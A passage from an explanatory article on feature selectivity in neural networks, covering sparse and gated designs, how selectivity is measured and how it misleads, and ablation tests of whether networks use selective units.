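# Feature selectivity in neural networks with sparse or gated units

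## Selective units, sparse activity and gates

Feature selectivity is the degree to which one component of a neural network responds to a particular property of its input more than to others. It matters to people who want to know how a network arrives at its outputs, because selective components are easy to describe. For example, a component that responds to French text and little else can be labeled "French text". Many components in ordinary networks cannot be labeled this way. Engineers have tried designs that might produce more selective components, including some that let only a few components be active at once and others that let one signal switch another on and off.

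A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. A *unit* is one position in a list (many authors say neuron, or channel for image networks), and its *activation* is the number at that position for a given input. The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and each one sets how much a unit in one layer affects a unit in the next. A layer typically computes weighted sums of its inputs, then applies a nonlinear function to each sum separately. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

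Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each block adds two things to the stream: the output of an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a feed-forward layer, or *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the standard MLP as W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. The weights W₁ map the stream's list x to a much longer list, the nonlinear function σ acts on each entry separately, and W₂ maps the result back to the stream's length. Most papers on language models use "neurons" to mean the entries of the longer list.

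A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not any single unit carries it. The term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used the one that defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, though they admit that this is slightly circular. They also treat features as directions, meaning particular mixtures of activations, so a single unit represents a feature on its own only when the feature's direction lies along that unit's axis.

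### What selectivity is not

A selective unit need not be sparse, have a single meaning, or be necessary to the network. The following example uses an invented unit in a language model, tested on 10,000 tokens.

| Kind of token | Number of tokens | Activation | Accuracy on these tokens with the unit set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 20 | 9 | unchanged |
| Closing brackets in code | 60 | 3 | falls by 12 points |
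| Surnames in legal citations | 40 | 2 | unchanged |
| Everything else | 9,880 | 0 | unchanged |

The unit's average activation is 9 on days of the week and about 0.03 on all other tokens, so by this measure it is strongly selective for days of the week. It is also sparse, since it is active on only 120 tokens, or 1.2%. A low firing rate alone cannot show that a unit responds to anything identifiable, because the rate would be the same if the 120 tokens had nothing in common.

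Someone who sorts the tokens by activation and reads only the top 20 will see nothing but weekdays, even though 100 of the 120 tokens that activate the unit are brackets and surnames. A unit is *monosemantic* if it responds to one feature over the whole range of its activations, including weak ones. This unit is *polysemantic* because it responds to several unrelated features. In real models, too, the strongest activations can make a unit look more selective than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, scored how distinguishable the texts that activate a given unit are, both for the MLP units of the language model Gemma 3 4B and for those of a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active layer trained to imitate the MLP. On the strongest activations, the MLP units scored about as well as the transcoder units. When the samples came from the full range,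 the MLP units' scores dropped noticeably more than the transcoder units' scores.

The last column of the table shows how important the unit is to the network's predictions. An *ablation* sets a unit to zero, its average or some other fixed value. Ablating this unit damages predictions about brackets but not those about weekdays, perhaps because other units carry the same information about weekdays. So the network uses this unit for something other than the feature it responds to most strongly. Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic only if interventions on it affect behaviour tied to both of two distinct concepts. The invented unit would not meet that definition, which is a good reason to distinguish what a unit responds to from how the network uses it.

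Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active units in an MLP layer, added a trained linear correction, and compared the result with transcoders. The transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately, but the pruned layer kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. The researchers infer that part of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

### Why a single unit might mean anything

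Whether it makes sense to look for meaning in single units depends on what the network does next with their activations. Suppose the next step only multiplies a layer's activations h by a weight matrix W. If we multiply h by any invertible matrix M and replace W with WM⁻¹, the output stays the same for every input, because (WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh. But each unit may now hold a different mixture of the old ones, so there is no reason to expect a single unit to be more meaningful than a random mixture of units. Elhage and colleagues, who set out this argument, say that such a layer has a *non-privileged basis*.

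A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks the rotational symmetry. For example, ReLU turns the values (1, −1) of two units into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the results differ, the rotation changes the computation, and the axes along which the function acts form a *privileged basis*. ReLU can pass or cut off a feature that lies along one of these axes on its own, whereas clipping a feature shared by several units also disturbs the other features those units represent. This somewhat favors features that line up with units but does not ensure that they will, and Elhage and colleagues describe a privileged basis only as the minimal condition for asking whether a unit is interpretable.

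The most direct evidence that the nonlinearity is responsible comes from *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), which introduced activation functions that act along axes other than the usual ones. After training, the activations clustered only around the new axes. Less direct evidence comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), in which Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of units (*circuits*) that account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits built from the MLP's hidden units, where the nonlinearity acts, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's outputs. The researchers attribute this to the privileged basis, but that is a hypothesis, and the hidden units and outputs also differ in other ways, including their number.

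The residual stream has weakly privileged axes, although by the same reasoning it should have none, since no coordinate-wise function acts on it. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit of one model to the best-correlated unit of another over 627 sentences, then repeated the matching after a random rotation. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference. The average correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models. The best possible rotation matched the models much better than the native axes did. In a family of models with saved training checkpoints, the advantage of the native axes was close to zero at the random start and grew with training. One possible cause is the Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm that scales the update of each weight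 separately. De Varda and colleagues add that a privileged axis need not be monosemantic, since it only has to carry more information about some target than a random direction does.

### Two kinds of sparsity

*Lifetime sparsity* is how rarely one unit fires over many inputs. *Population sparsity*, also called activation sparsity in networks, is how few units fire on one input. In a grid with one row for each input and one column for each unit, lifetime sparsity describes a column and population sparsity describes a row. Foldiak and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding* that for units that are simply on or off, the average firing rate is the same for columns and rows, because both averages divide the number of cells where a unit fires by the size of the grid.

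The averages can still hide a great deal. One measure, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies in both directions, is

S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

For lifetime sparsity, the rᵢ are one unit's responses to n inputs; for population sparsity, they are the responses of n units to one input. S is 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. With four on/off units and four inputs, if each unit fires on only one input and no two units share an input, S is 1 on both measures. If all four units fire on only the first input, lifetime S is still 1 for each unit, but population S on that input is 0. In both cases, a quarter of the responses are non-zero. Foldiak and Endres use perfectly correlated units like these to show that a penalty on each unit's own activity cannot guarantee a sparse code,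 and they add the requirement that the input can be reconstructed from the code.

Units can be broadly tuned even when only a few are active at a time. In the auditory cortex of awake rats, *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* found that only a small fraction of neurons responded vigorously to any given tone, although the neurons were broadly tuned to frequency. Half of the cells had no significant response to any of the sounds, and many of the others responded briefly or weakly. Sparse filtering, an algorithm for learning features, guards against silent units with a separate condition, high dispersal, which requires all units to have roughly the same overall activity. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) notes that lifetime sparsity is often called selectivity, which can confuse readers.

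Some evidence suggests that selectivity and sparse activity occur together in artificial networks. In vision models, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that units which tend to be active when others are inactive score higher on an index of interpretability. This is a correlation among units in trained networks, so it doesn't show whether forcing units to fire alone would make them interpretable.

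### Five designs and one argument

The designs intervene at different places:

- Competition among units lets strong activations suppress weak ones in the same layer, so that few remain.
- A multiplicative gate computes two signals from the input and multiplies them, so that one can scale the other or shut it off.
- Routing among experts splits a layer into parallel sub-networks, the *experts*, and a small component called the *router* sends each token to only a few of them.
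- Sparse weights fix most of the connections between units at zero, so that each unit has few inputs and outputs.
- A *sparse autoencoder* leaves the network as it is and adds a wide, sparsely active layer after training, which learns to reconstruct the network's activations from a few of its own units at a time.

The first four change the network itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives an observer new units to examine. Whether the network contains anything that corresponds to those units is a separate question.

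The hope behind such designs, where the purpose is oversight, runs roughly as follows.

1. The design pushes features onto single units.
2. The selectivity that results is real over all activations, and the network uses the units.
3. The same selective units reappear when someone retrains the network.
4. An auditor can therefore rely on them.

Features may never align with single units. A network can gain by storing more features than it has units, and this benefit may outweigh the effect of a privileged basis. Network design still makes a difference, though. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual activation function of a transformer's MLP with a competitive one. The share of units for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, with a smaller gain in the largest model.

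That experiment also shows that finding selective units does not settle what the network uses. With the competitive function alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. An extra LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations, recovered the loss. But rescaling also enlarges small activations, and *Softmax Linear Units* suggests that this lets features spread over many units pass through in values too small for anyone inspecting the units to notice. The units that look selective may well be selective, while some of the computation happens elsewhere.

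Even if the units are clean and the network depends on them, another training run from a different random start might assign features to units differently. The first network might have one unit for dogs' heads, while the second has separate units for snouts and ears. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that the basis matters but that no unique basis is needed to reach the same accuracy. Barez and colleagues likewise find better support for the claim that networks converge on similar algorithms than for the claim that they converge on the same internal representations. This variation may be tolerable for an auditor who examines a single frozen model, but it is much less so when the developer ships a retrained version every few months and the auditor's list of labelled units no longer applies.

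Sparse autoencoders and transcoders can be retrained while the network itself stays fixed, and their units compared across runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with transcoders. In one with 32,000 units, about 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and some 7,600 of those were near-copies of single MLP units. In their widest transcoder, with a million units, about 22,000 had a match, and fewer than half of these were near-copies. At that size, recurring units therefore seem less closely tied to the network's own units than the paper's summary suggests.

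Units could pass all of these tests and still be inadequate for an audit, which requires more than a good label. If a unit fires reliably on instructions to conceal something, an auditor can learn from its firing, but its inactivity is informative only if no other unit carries the same feature, say for instructions in another language. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one genuine causal pathway and miss others that produce the same behaviour, and that validating a mechanism does not automatically give control over what the model does. Other components can compensate for the one an auditor switches off, and an intervention that works on the test inputs may fail on different ones.

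## How selectivity is measured, and how the measures mislead

Researchers measure selectivity mainly by comparing a unit's average activation across classes, reading the inputs that activate it most strongly, testing how well a few units predict a concept, or having a language model describe the unit and then checking the description. These methods can give very different results for the same unit, often because each covers only some of the inputs on which the unit is active or inactive.

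### Comparing class averages

The *class selectivity index* applies to networks that sort inputs, usually images, into classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. A unit in an image network has one activation for each location in the image, so they first average over locations. They then average over the test images of each class, and compare the highest class mean, μ_max, with the mean for all other classes, μ_rest:

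selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

If the two means are 0.8 and 0.2, the index is 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. It is 0 when all the class means are equal and 1 when the unit is active for only one class.

A class average doesn't show which features of the class activate a unit. Imagine that a quarter of the fire-engine photos in a dataset show a raised ladder, another quarter show a brick wall, and a unit has an activation of 1.6 on photos with either feature and 0 on all others. Its mean for fire engines is 0.8. If one in eight of the other photos shows a brick wall, the mean for the rest is 0.2, and the index is again 0.6. Yet the unit responds to two unrelated patterns and has zero activation on half of the fire-engine photos. The index can also miss real selectivity, since a unit that responds only to wheels will get a low score if many classes have wheels. Morcos and colleagues note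 that they examined selectivity for classes and not for features in general. Because a unit with a little information about every class has a low index, they also repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as when batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the index and raised the mutual information.

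In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) computed several measures for the same units of AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. One unit had an index of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but neither was the most common class among the images that activated it most. Gale and colleagues also invented data to show how much the index can mislead. If a single image from a class activates a unit and nothing else does, the index is 1. If a unit is highly active for all images, but slightly more active for every image of one class than for any other image, the index is close to 0. With means of 0.85 for that class and 0.75 for the other images, for example, it is 0.1/1.6, or about 0.06.

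### Reading the strongest examples

A more direct method is to read the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Elhage and colleagues did this in *Softmax Linear Units* to compare models with and without the competitive activation function. For each unit, an evaluator spent one or two minutes looking for a common theme in about 20 passages, with the tokens that activated the unit highlighted. The unit counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The evaluators did not know which model a unit came from. However, the passages were chosen for high activation, so evaluators saw few cases where the pattern occurred and the unit did not activate. A unit that responds to only some mentions of music could therefore pass as a music unit.

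Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about this measure. They had hoped that a unit with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least for networks designed to give strong activations a single meaning, and they now consider the measure a poor guide for experiments on such networks. A new design can raise the score by moving unrelated features into weak activations, which the measure leaves out. One of the original evaluators, who seemed less willing to ignore small activations, rated about 20% of the ordinary models' units interpretable, while the other two rated about 40%.

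The images that activate a unit most can leave out much of how it responds. Of the 60 images that most activate one AlexNet unit, 59 show Monarch butterflies, which makes it an "object detector" by a criterion that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2015 (more than 75% of the top images). But Gale and colleagues point out that those 59 images are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset, and that 72 Monarchs do not activate the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold includes more Monarchs but also many other images. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold with the best trade-off between hits and false alarms were not Monarchs. This is partly because Monarchs are so rare. The dataset has 721,536 images, so including even a tenth of the others would add about 72,000 wrong ones. Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks have no object detectors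 in their hidden layers, though they accept that this depends on how strictly one defines a detector. They tested units only against the network's own classes, so a unit that responded perfectly to orange wings with black veins would fail their test if other insects in the dataset had such wings.

The top examples also depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied units in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set looks like good evidence that the unit has a simple meaning, but the three meanings are unrelated.

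Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from single units, 82% of the sets from random directions (arbitrary mixtures of units), and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

Their main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related sentences. Each dataset also occupies its own part of the space, so the cluster differs between datasets. Some annotators were also much quicker than others to see patterns. The units belong to the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect features to line up with single units, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the hidden units of MLPs. Some meanings were stable.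 For 1.9% of the unit-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce.

Two further methods, used on image networks, look more objective but can also mislead. In activation maximization, an algorithm generates the image that activates a unit most. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that the result varies with the starting image and the random seed, and that someone still has to interpret it. When Gale and colleagues showed such images to volunteers, fewer than 5% of the units in two hidden layers had images that at least 80% of viewers recognized as containing an object. Network dissection measures how closely the region where a unit is active matches the region that people have labeled with a concept. The score is the area of overlap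 divided by the total area the two regions cover. Freiesleben criticizes the passing score of 0.04 as surprisingly low. Two regions of 100 pixels each would pass if they shared only 8 pixels (8/192 is about 0.042). In the image network GoogLeNet, the unit with the highest score for buses had no buses in the 100 images that activated it most.

### Precision and recall of a description

A description such as "active on days of the week" can be wrong in two ways. Its *precision* is the share of inputs fitting the description on which the unit is active. Its *recall* is the share of the unit's activations that the description covers. The invented unit that responds to weekdays, brackets and surnames is active on every weekday, so the description has 100% precision, but it covers only 20 of the unit's 120 activations, a recall of 17%. For the AlexNet unit, "strongly active on Monarch butterflies"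 has high recall but low precision, because it covers 59 of the 60 strongest activations but only 5% of Monarchs produce an activation that strong. Gale and colleagues report the reverse, high precision and low recall, because they treat the unit as a detector of butterflies rather than the description as a predictor of the unit's activity.

Recall also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. For the weekday unit it is 100% over the 20 strongest activations and 17% over all of them. Some researchers therefore sample from the whole range. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did so with an intruder test, which needs no written description. A judge sees four inputs that activate a unit and one that does not, and must pick out the one that does not. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Each unit had six trials in every tenth of its activation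 range that contained examples. It counted as interpretable if the judge was right at least half the time. The result also depends on this passing mark. Under a looser one, which required only a result significantly better than chance, 61 of the 141 units would have passed.

Testing a unit without a description prevents a badly written one from lowering the unit's score, which was a motive for the two methods in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025). But an auditor will eventually need a description, and an intruder test cannot show whether it is right. The test also provides little information about precision, since it never checks whether the unit stays inactive on inputs that fit the pattern.

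### Predicting a concept from a few units

Probing works in the other direction, starting from a concept and looking for units that carry it. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, and in *k-sparse probing* it may use only k units. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, applied the method to 58 concepts, including parts of speech and types of code, in language models with and without expert routing. For each concept they started with 5,000 tokens, half of which had the concept. They then ranked each unit j by

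aⱼ = |mean of hⱼ with the concept − mean of hⱼ without it|

where hⱼ is the unit's activation. They kept the k highest-ranked units, trained a logistic regression on three quarters of the tokens and tested it on the rest, for values of k from 1 to 64. Their measure of success was the F1 score, which combines the probe's precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect probe.

If the F1 score is 0.94 with one unit and 0.96 with 64, the other 63 units add almost nothing, and the usual conclusion is that a single unit carries the concept. If the score rises from 0.55 to 0.96, the concept seems to be spread over many units. A small gap is evidence that one unit is enough to identify the concept, but that unit may respond to other things as well. Herbst and colleagues go further and take a good score at k = 1 to suggest that the unit is monosemantic. The invented weekday unit is a counterexample.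 Its activation is 9 on weekdays and at most 3 on anything else, so a threshold of 6 separates weekdays perfectly and the probe scores 1, even though the unit also responds to brackets and surnames.

A large difference in mean activation can also mislead, because ranking units by it favors those with large activations. Suppose one unit is always at 0.1 when the concept is present and at 0 when it is absent, while another averages 5 when it is present and 4 when it is absent, but varies widely around both averages. The second unit ranks higher because its means differ by 1 rather than 0.1, although the first separates the two cases perfectly. At k = 1, the probe will then use the second unit and do badly, even though the first would have been enough.

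Comparisons between models can also mislead. Herbst and colleagues trained probes on every layer, and on every expert in models that had them, and reported the best result for each concept. The best score tends to rise by chance as the number of candidates grows, which favors models with many experts. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the scores for different models come from different tasks.

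### Automated interpretation scores

A sparse autoencoder can have many thousands of units, too many for people to read examples for each. Language models now do most of this work, in three steps:

1. One model sees texts that activate a unit and writes a description of what they have in common.
2. A second model reads the description and predicts the unit's activity on texts that the first model did not see.
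3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations.

The second step has several versions. In *simulation*, the model predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values, so chance performance scores 0. In *detection*, it judges whether the unit is active anywhere in a text. In *fuzzing*, it receives a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

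The benchmark suite SAEBench uses a form of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines its score as the share of texts on which the judge is right, so 12 correct answers out of 15 give 0.8. Whether 0.8 is good depends on how many of the texts activate the unit. If the unit is silent on 12 of the 15, a judge that always answers "silent" also gets 0.8. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this by averaging the judge's accuracy on texts where the unit is active with its accuracy on texts where it is silent, so a judge that always answers "silent" gets 0.5.

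The kind of examples matters as much as their number. Suppose a unit responds only to surnames in legal citations, but its description is "legal text". If the silent examples are random web pages, hardly any will be legal, and the description will look almost perfect. If they are contracts and statutes, the judge will wrongly expect the unit to be active on all of them, and balanced accuracy will fall to 0.5. Random silent examples therefore barely test a description's precision, and active examples from the top of the range barely test its recall, for the same reason that reading the top examples doesn't test it.

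van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices affect the scores. They used sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, scored about 250 units in each experiment, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives their intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between units. A value near 1 means that units keep their scores when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means that the scores are mostly noise. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

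| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of active examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The first row is the most worrying, because a new draw from the same texts should change very little. In simulation and detection, the ten best units in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Averages were steadier, with mean detection scores on Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. So these scores may be good enough to characterize a large set of units but useless for picking out the most interpretable ones, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

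The low correlations could also arise because the units hardly differ in quality, or because some units are specialized and so score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between two general collections of web text. They also compared three sparse autoencoder designs and found that design explained less of the variation in scores than the choices in the procedure did. This may be because the three designs are about equally interpretable. Even so, a small difference between scores in two papers is weak evidence that one design is better.

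*C²R* (2026) compared a language-model judge, GPT-5-mini, with human annotators and found that they gave the same answers 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures refer to the same yes-or-no answers, then about 95% of the answers must have been all "yes" or all "no", since an even split with that much agreement would give a correlation of about 0.95. The 97.3% would then be weaker evidence that the judge is accurate, because a judge that always gave the more common answer would match the annotators about 95% of the time. Scores from a second judge, GPT-5, correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94.

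Agreement with people is of little use if the test items reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 sparse autoencoder units on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such units with their descriptions. The active examples were 17-token excerpts, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, ignoring the description and the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. On an older set of simulation tests from OpenAI, which lists each unit's most active texts first, predicting activity on the first five texts gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen chose this second rule after seeing the data.

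Neuronpedia does not store which tokens the scorers saw marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software. If the marks on silent examples had been in random positions, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and that score does not depend on their positions. These results do not show that the language models used such shortcuts, and on the few items where the middle-token rule was wrong, they rarely gave the same answer. With one scorer, Chen also found that units' rankings on the stored excerpts and on ordinary text correlated at 0.73, which suggests more stability than van der Ben and colleagues found. However, a score of 0.838 is hard to interpret when a rule that uses no information about the unit can beat it.

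### Baselines

One remedy is to give each unit another unit's description and score it again. Any score that remains cannot come from the description. Chen tried this on 49 units, using ordinary text cut at random points. One commercial model's simulations had an average correlation of 0.331 when it used the right descriptions and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones, so the descriptions carried real information in this test.

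The random directions in Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment provide a similar baseline for top examples. If arbitrary mixtures of units look as meaningful as single units, patterns in the top examples are not evidence that single units are special. Another baseline is a network with the same architecture and random weights. Its units can still respond selectively to a particular word without any training, because different words enter the network as different lists of numbers. This comparison is especially important because, as Chen notes, common scores can be high for sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights.

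A more demanding test changes one property of the input and keeps the rest fixed. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) first matched units to concepts that people had labeled in images. It then changed a single attribute in synthetic images and checked whether the matched units responded selectively and in the right direction. Wider autoencoders sometimes did worse on this test, even though they have more units to match with concepts. The test depends on good labels and can only find concepts that someone thought to label.

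## Whether a network uses its selective units

A unit can be perfectly selective for one feature and still have no effect on the output, for instance if all its outgoing weights are close to zero. To test whether a network uses a unit, researchers ablate it by replacing its activation, then compare the output with that of the intact network. The result depends on the replacement value, on what the other units do, and on which outputs the researchers measure.

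### What to put in a unit's place

*Zero ablation* sets a unit's activation to 0, which removes everything the unit contributes, including any constant part. For example, a unit whose activation always lies between 4.9 and 5.1 carries almost no information about the input, but training has adjusted the next layer to receive about 5 from it, so setting it to 0 may do a lot of damage.

*Mean ablation* sets a unit's activation to its average over a dataset, which removes the variation and keeps the constant part. However, the average may be a value the unit never takes. For example, a unit that is 10 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1.

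*Resampled ablation* replaces the unit's activation with its activation on a different input. To test whether a unit carries grammatical number, a researcher could run the network on "The parents" but give the unit the activation it had on "The parent". The value is realistic, and the two inputs differ only in number. But the resulting combination of activations may never occur normally, since one unit indicates a singular noun while the others indicate a plural.

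Any of these methods may worsen the output by giving later layers unusual values rather than by removing information. Morcos and colleagues compared two of the methods in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and found that mean ablation did significantly more damage than zero ablation. This may be because ReLU often outputs exactly 0, so 0 is a normal input for the next layer and the mean is not. Arora and colleagues mostly use mean ablation on Llama 3.1, which has a smoother activation function, and note that zeros may fall outside the normal range of activations.

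### Why an ablation may show nothing

Suppose that units A and B both have an activation of 1 on days of the week and 0 otherwise, and that a later unit turns on when A + B is above 0.5. If we ablate either A or B alone, the sum on a day of the week is still 1, so the later unit still turns on. If we ablate both, it never turns on. Testing units one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although the network depends on the pair.

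The backup may also be inactive until the unit it backs up fails. Let w be 1 on weekdays and 0 otherwise, and let B = ReLU(w − A). While A works normally, B is always 0, so nobody could discover B's role by recording its activity then. When we set A to 0, B rises to 1 on weekdays, and A + B stays the same.

Some training methods encourage such copies. *Dropout* switches off a random share of units at each training step, and Morcos and colleagues reason that a network can withstand this by copying information to just enough other units. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated units passed the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorized randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on the true labels.

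Ablating groups of units can reveal this redundancy, but there are too many groups to test them all. A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs. Researchers therefore usually select a promising group with a method that takes less computation, then test the group as a whole.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A group that accounts for a behaviour should be enough to produce it, and the rest of the network should not be able to produce it without the group. Arora and colleagues measure both properties. They first choose a number m that captures the behaviour, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" after "The parents". They then compute m for the whole model, for the circuit alone (with everything else ablated), for the rest alone (with the circuit ablated), and for a model with everything ablated:

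faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_nothing) / (m_whole − m_nothing)

completeness = (m_rest − m_nothing) / (m_whole − m_nothing)

Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with everything ablated. If m is 4.6 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If m is 1.4 with only the rest of the model intact, the circuit's completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

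Completeness can reveal redundancy that faithfulness misses. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and the circuit contains only one, the circuit alone may give 5, the same as the full model, for a perfect faithfulness of 1. But the model without the circuit still has the other copy and also gives 5, so completeness is 1, the worst result. A good score on either measure doesn't guarantee that the circuit works on every input, because both use averages. A circuit that gives 3 on half the inputs and 7 on the other half has the same faithfulness as one that always gives 5.

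### Selective units in image networks

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues ablated the units of three networks, one trained on handwritten digits, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. They compared each unit's class selectivity index with how much ablating it hurt the network's performance on test images. For the digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this effect came from early layers. On ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating others.

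Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which generalized poorly relied more on single units. Among 200 networks with the same design trained on CIFAR-10, the five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. They suggest that highly selective units might harm performance, and that studying them might mislead researchers about how networks work.

But overall performance is a poor measure of a selective unit's importance. If a unit matters for only one of 1,000 equally common classes, complete failure on that class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They used AlexNet and the newer ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photos of 365 kinds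 of scenes. Ablating an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 15 points on bedrooms and 23 points on youth hostels. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when ablated individually.

Picking the worst of 365 classes will make almost any ablation look harmful, since accuracy on some classes will drop by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's activations at random, setting one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotating back. Ablating these random directions reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class less than ablating real units did, which suggests that the network relies more on individual units than on random directions.

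Removing more selective units also tended to reduce accuracy more on the worst-affected class, even though it reduced overall accuracy less. The two studies' results therefore agree on overall accuracy, and the second study adds that selective units matter for particular classes. The objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, where losing a whole class would lower overall accuracy by 10 percentage points.

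Selectivity is an unreliable guide to which class a unit supports. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier that used a unit's selectivity for every class to predict which class would be most harmed by removing the unit. It was right for 38% of the units in two networks not used in training, compared with about 0.3% for uniform guessing. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for specific classes, and some for none.

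Accuracy on a class also depends on groups of units. Ablating the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28%, and ablating the top ten lowered it by more than 40%, while ablating random units made almost no difference. When Zhou and colleagues applied 50% dropout to the last convolutional layer during training, ablating single units there did much less damage to particular classes, but ablations in the preceding layer did more. Specialization had partly moved to that earlier layer, so testing only the last layer would overstate how much specialization was lost.

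### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a unit disappears from a network that has learned to use it. It cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the quantity that training minimizes:

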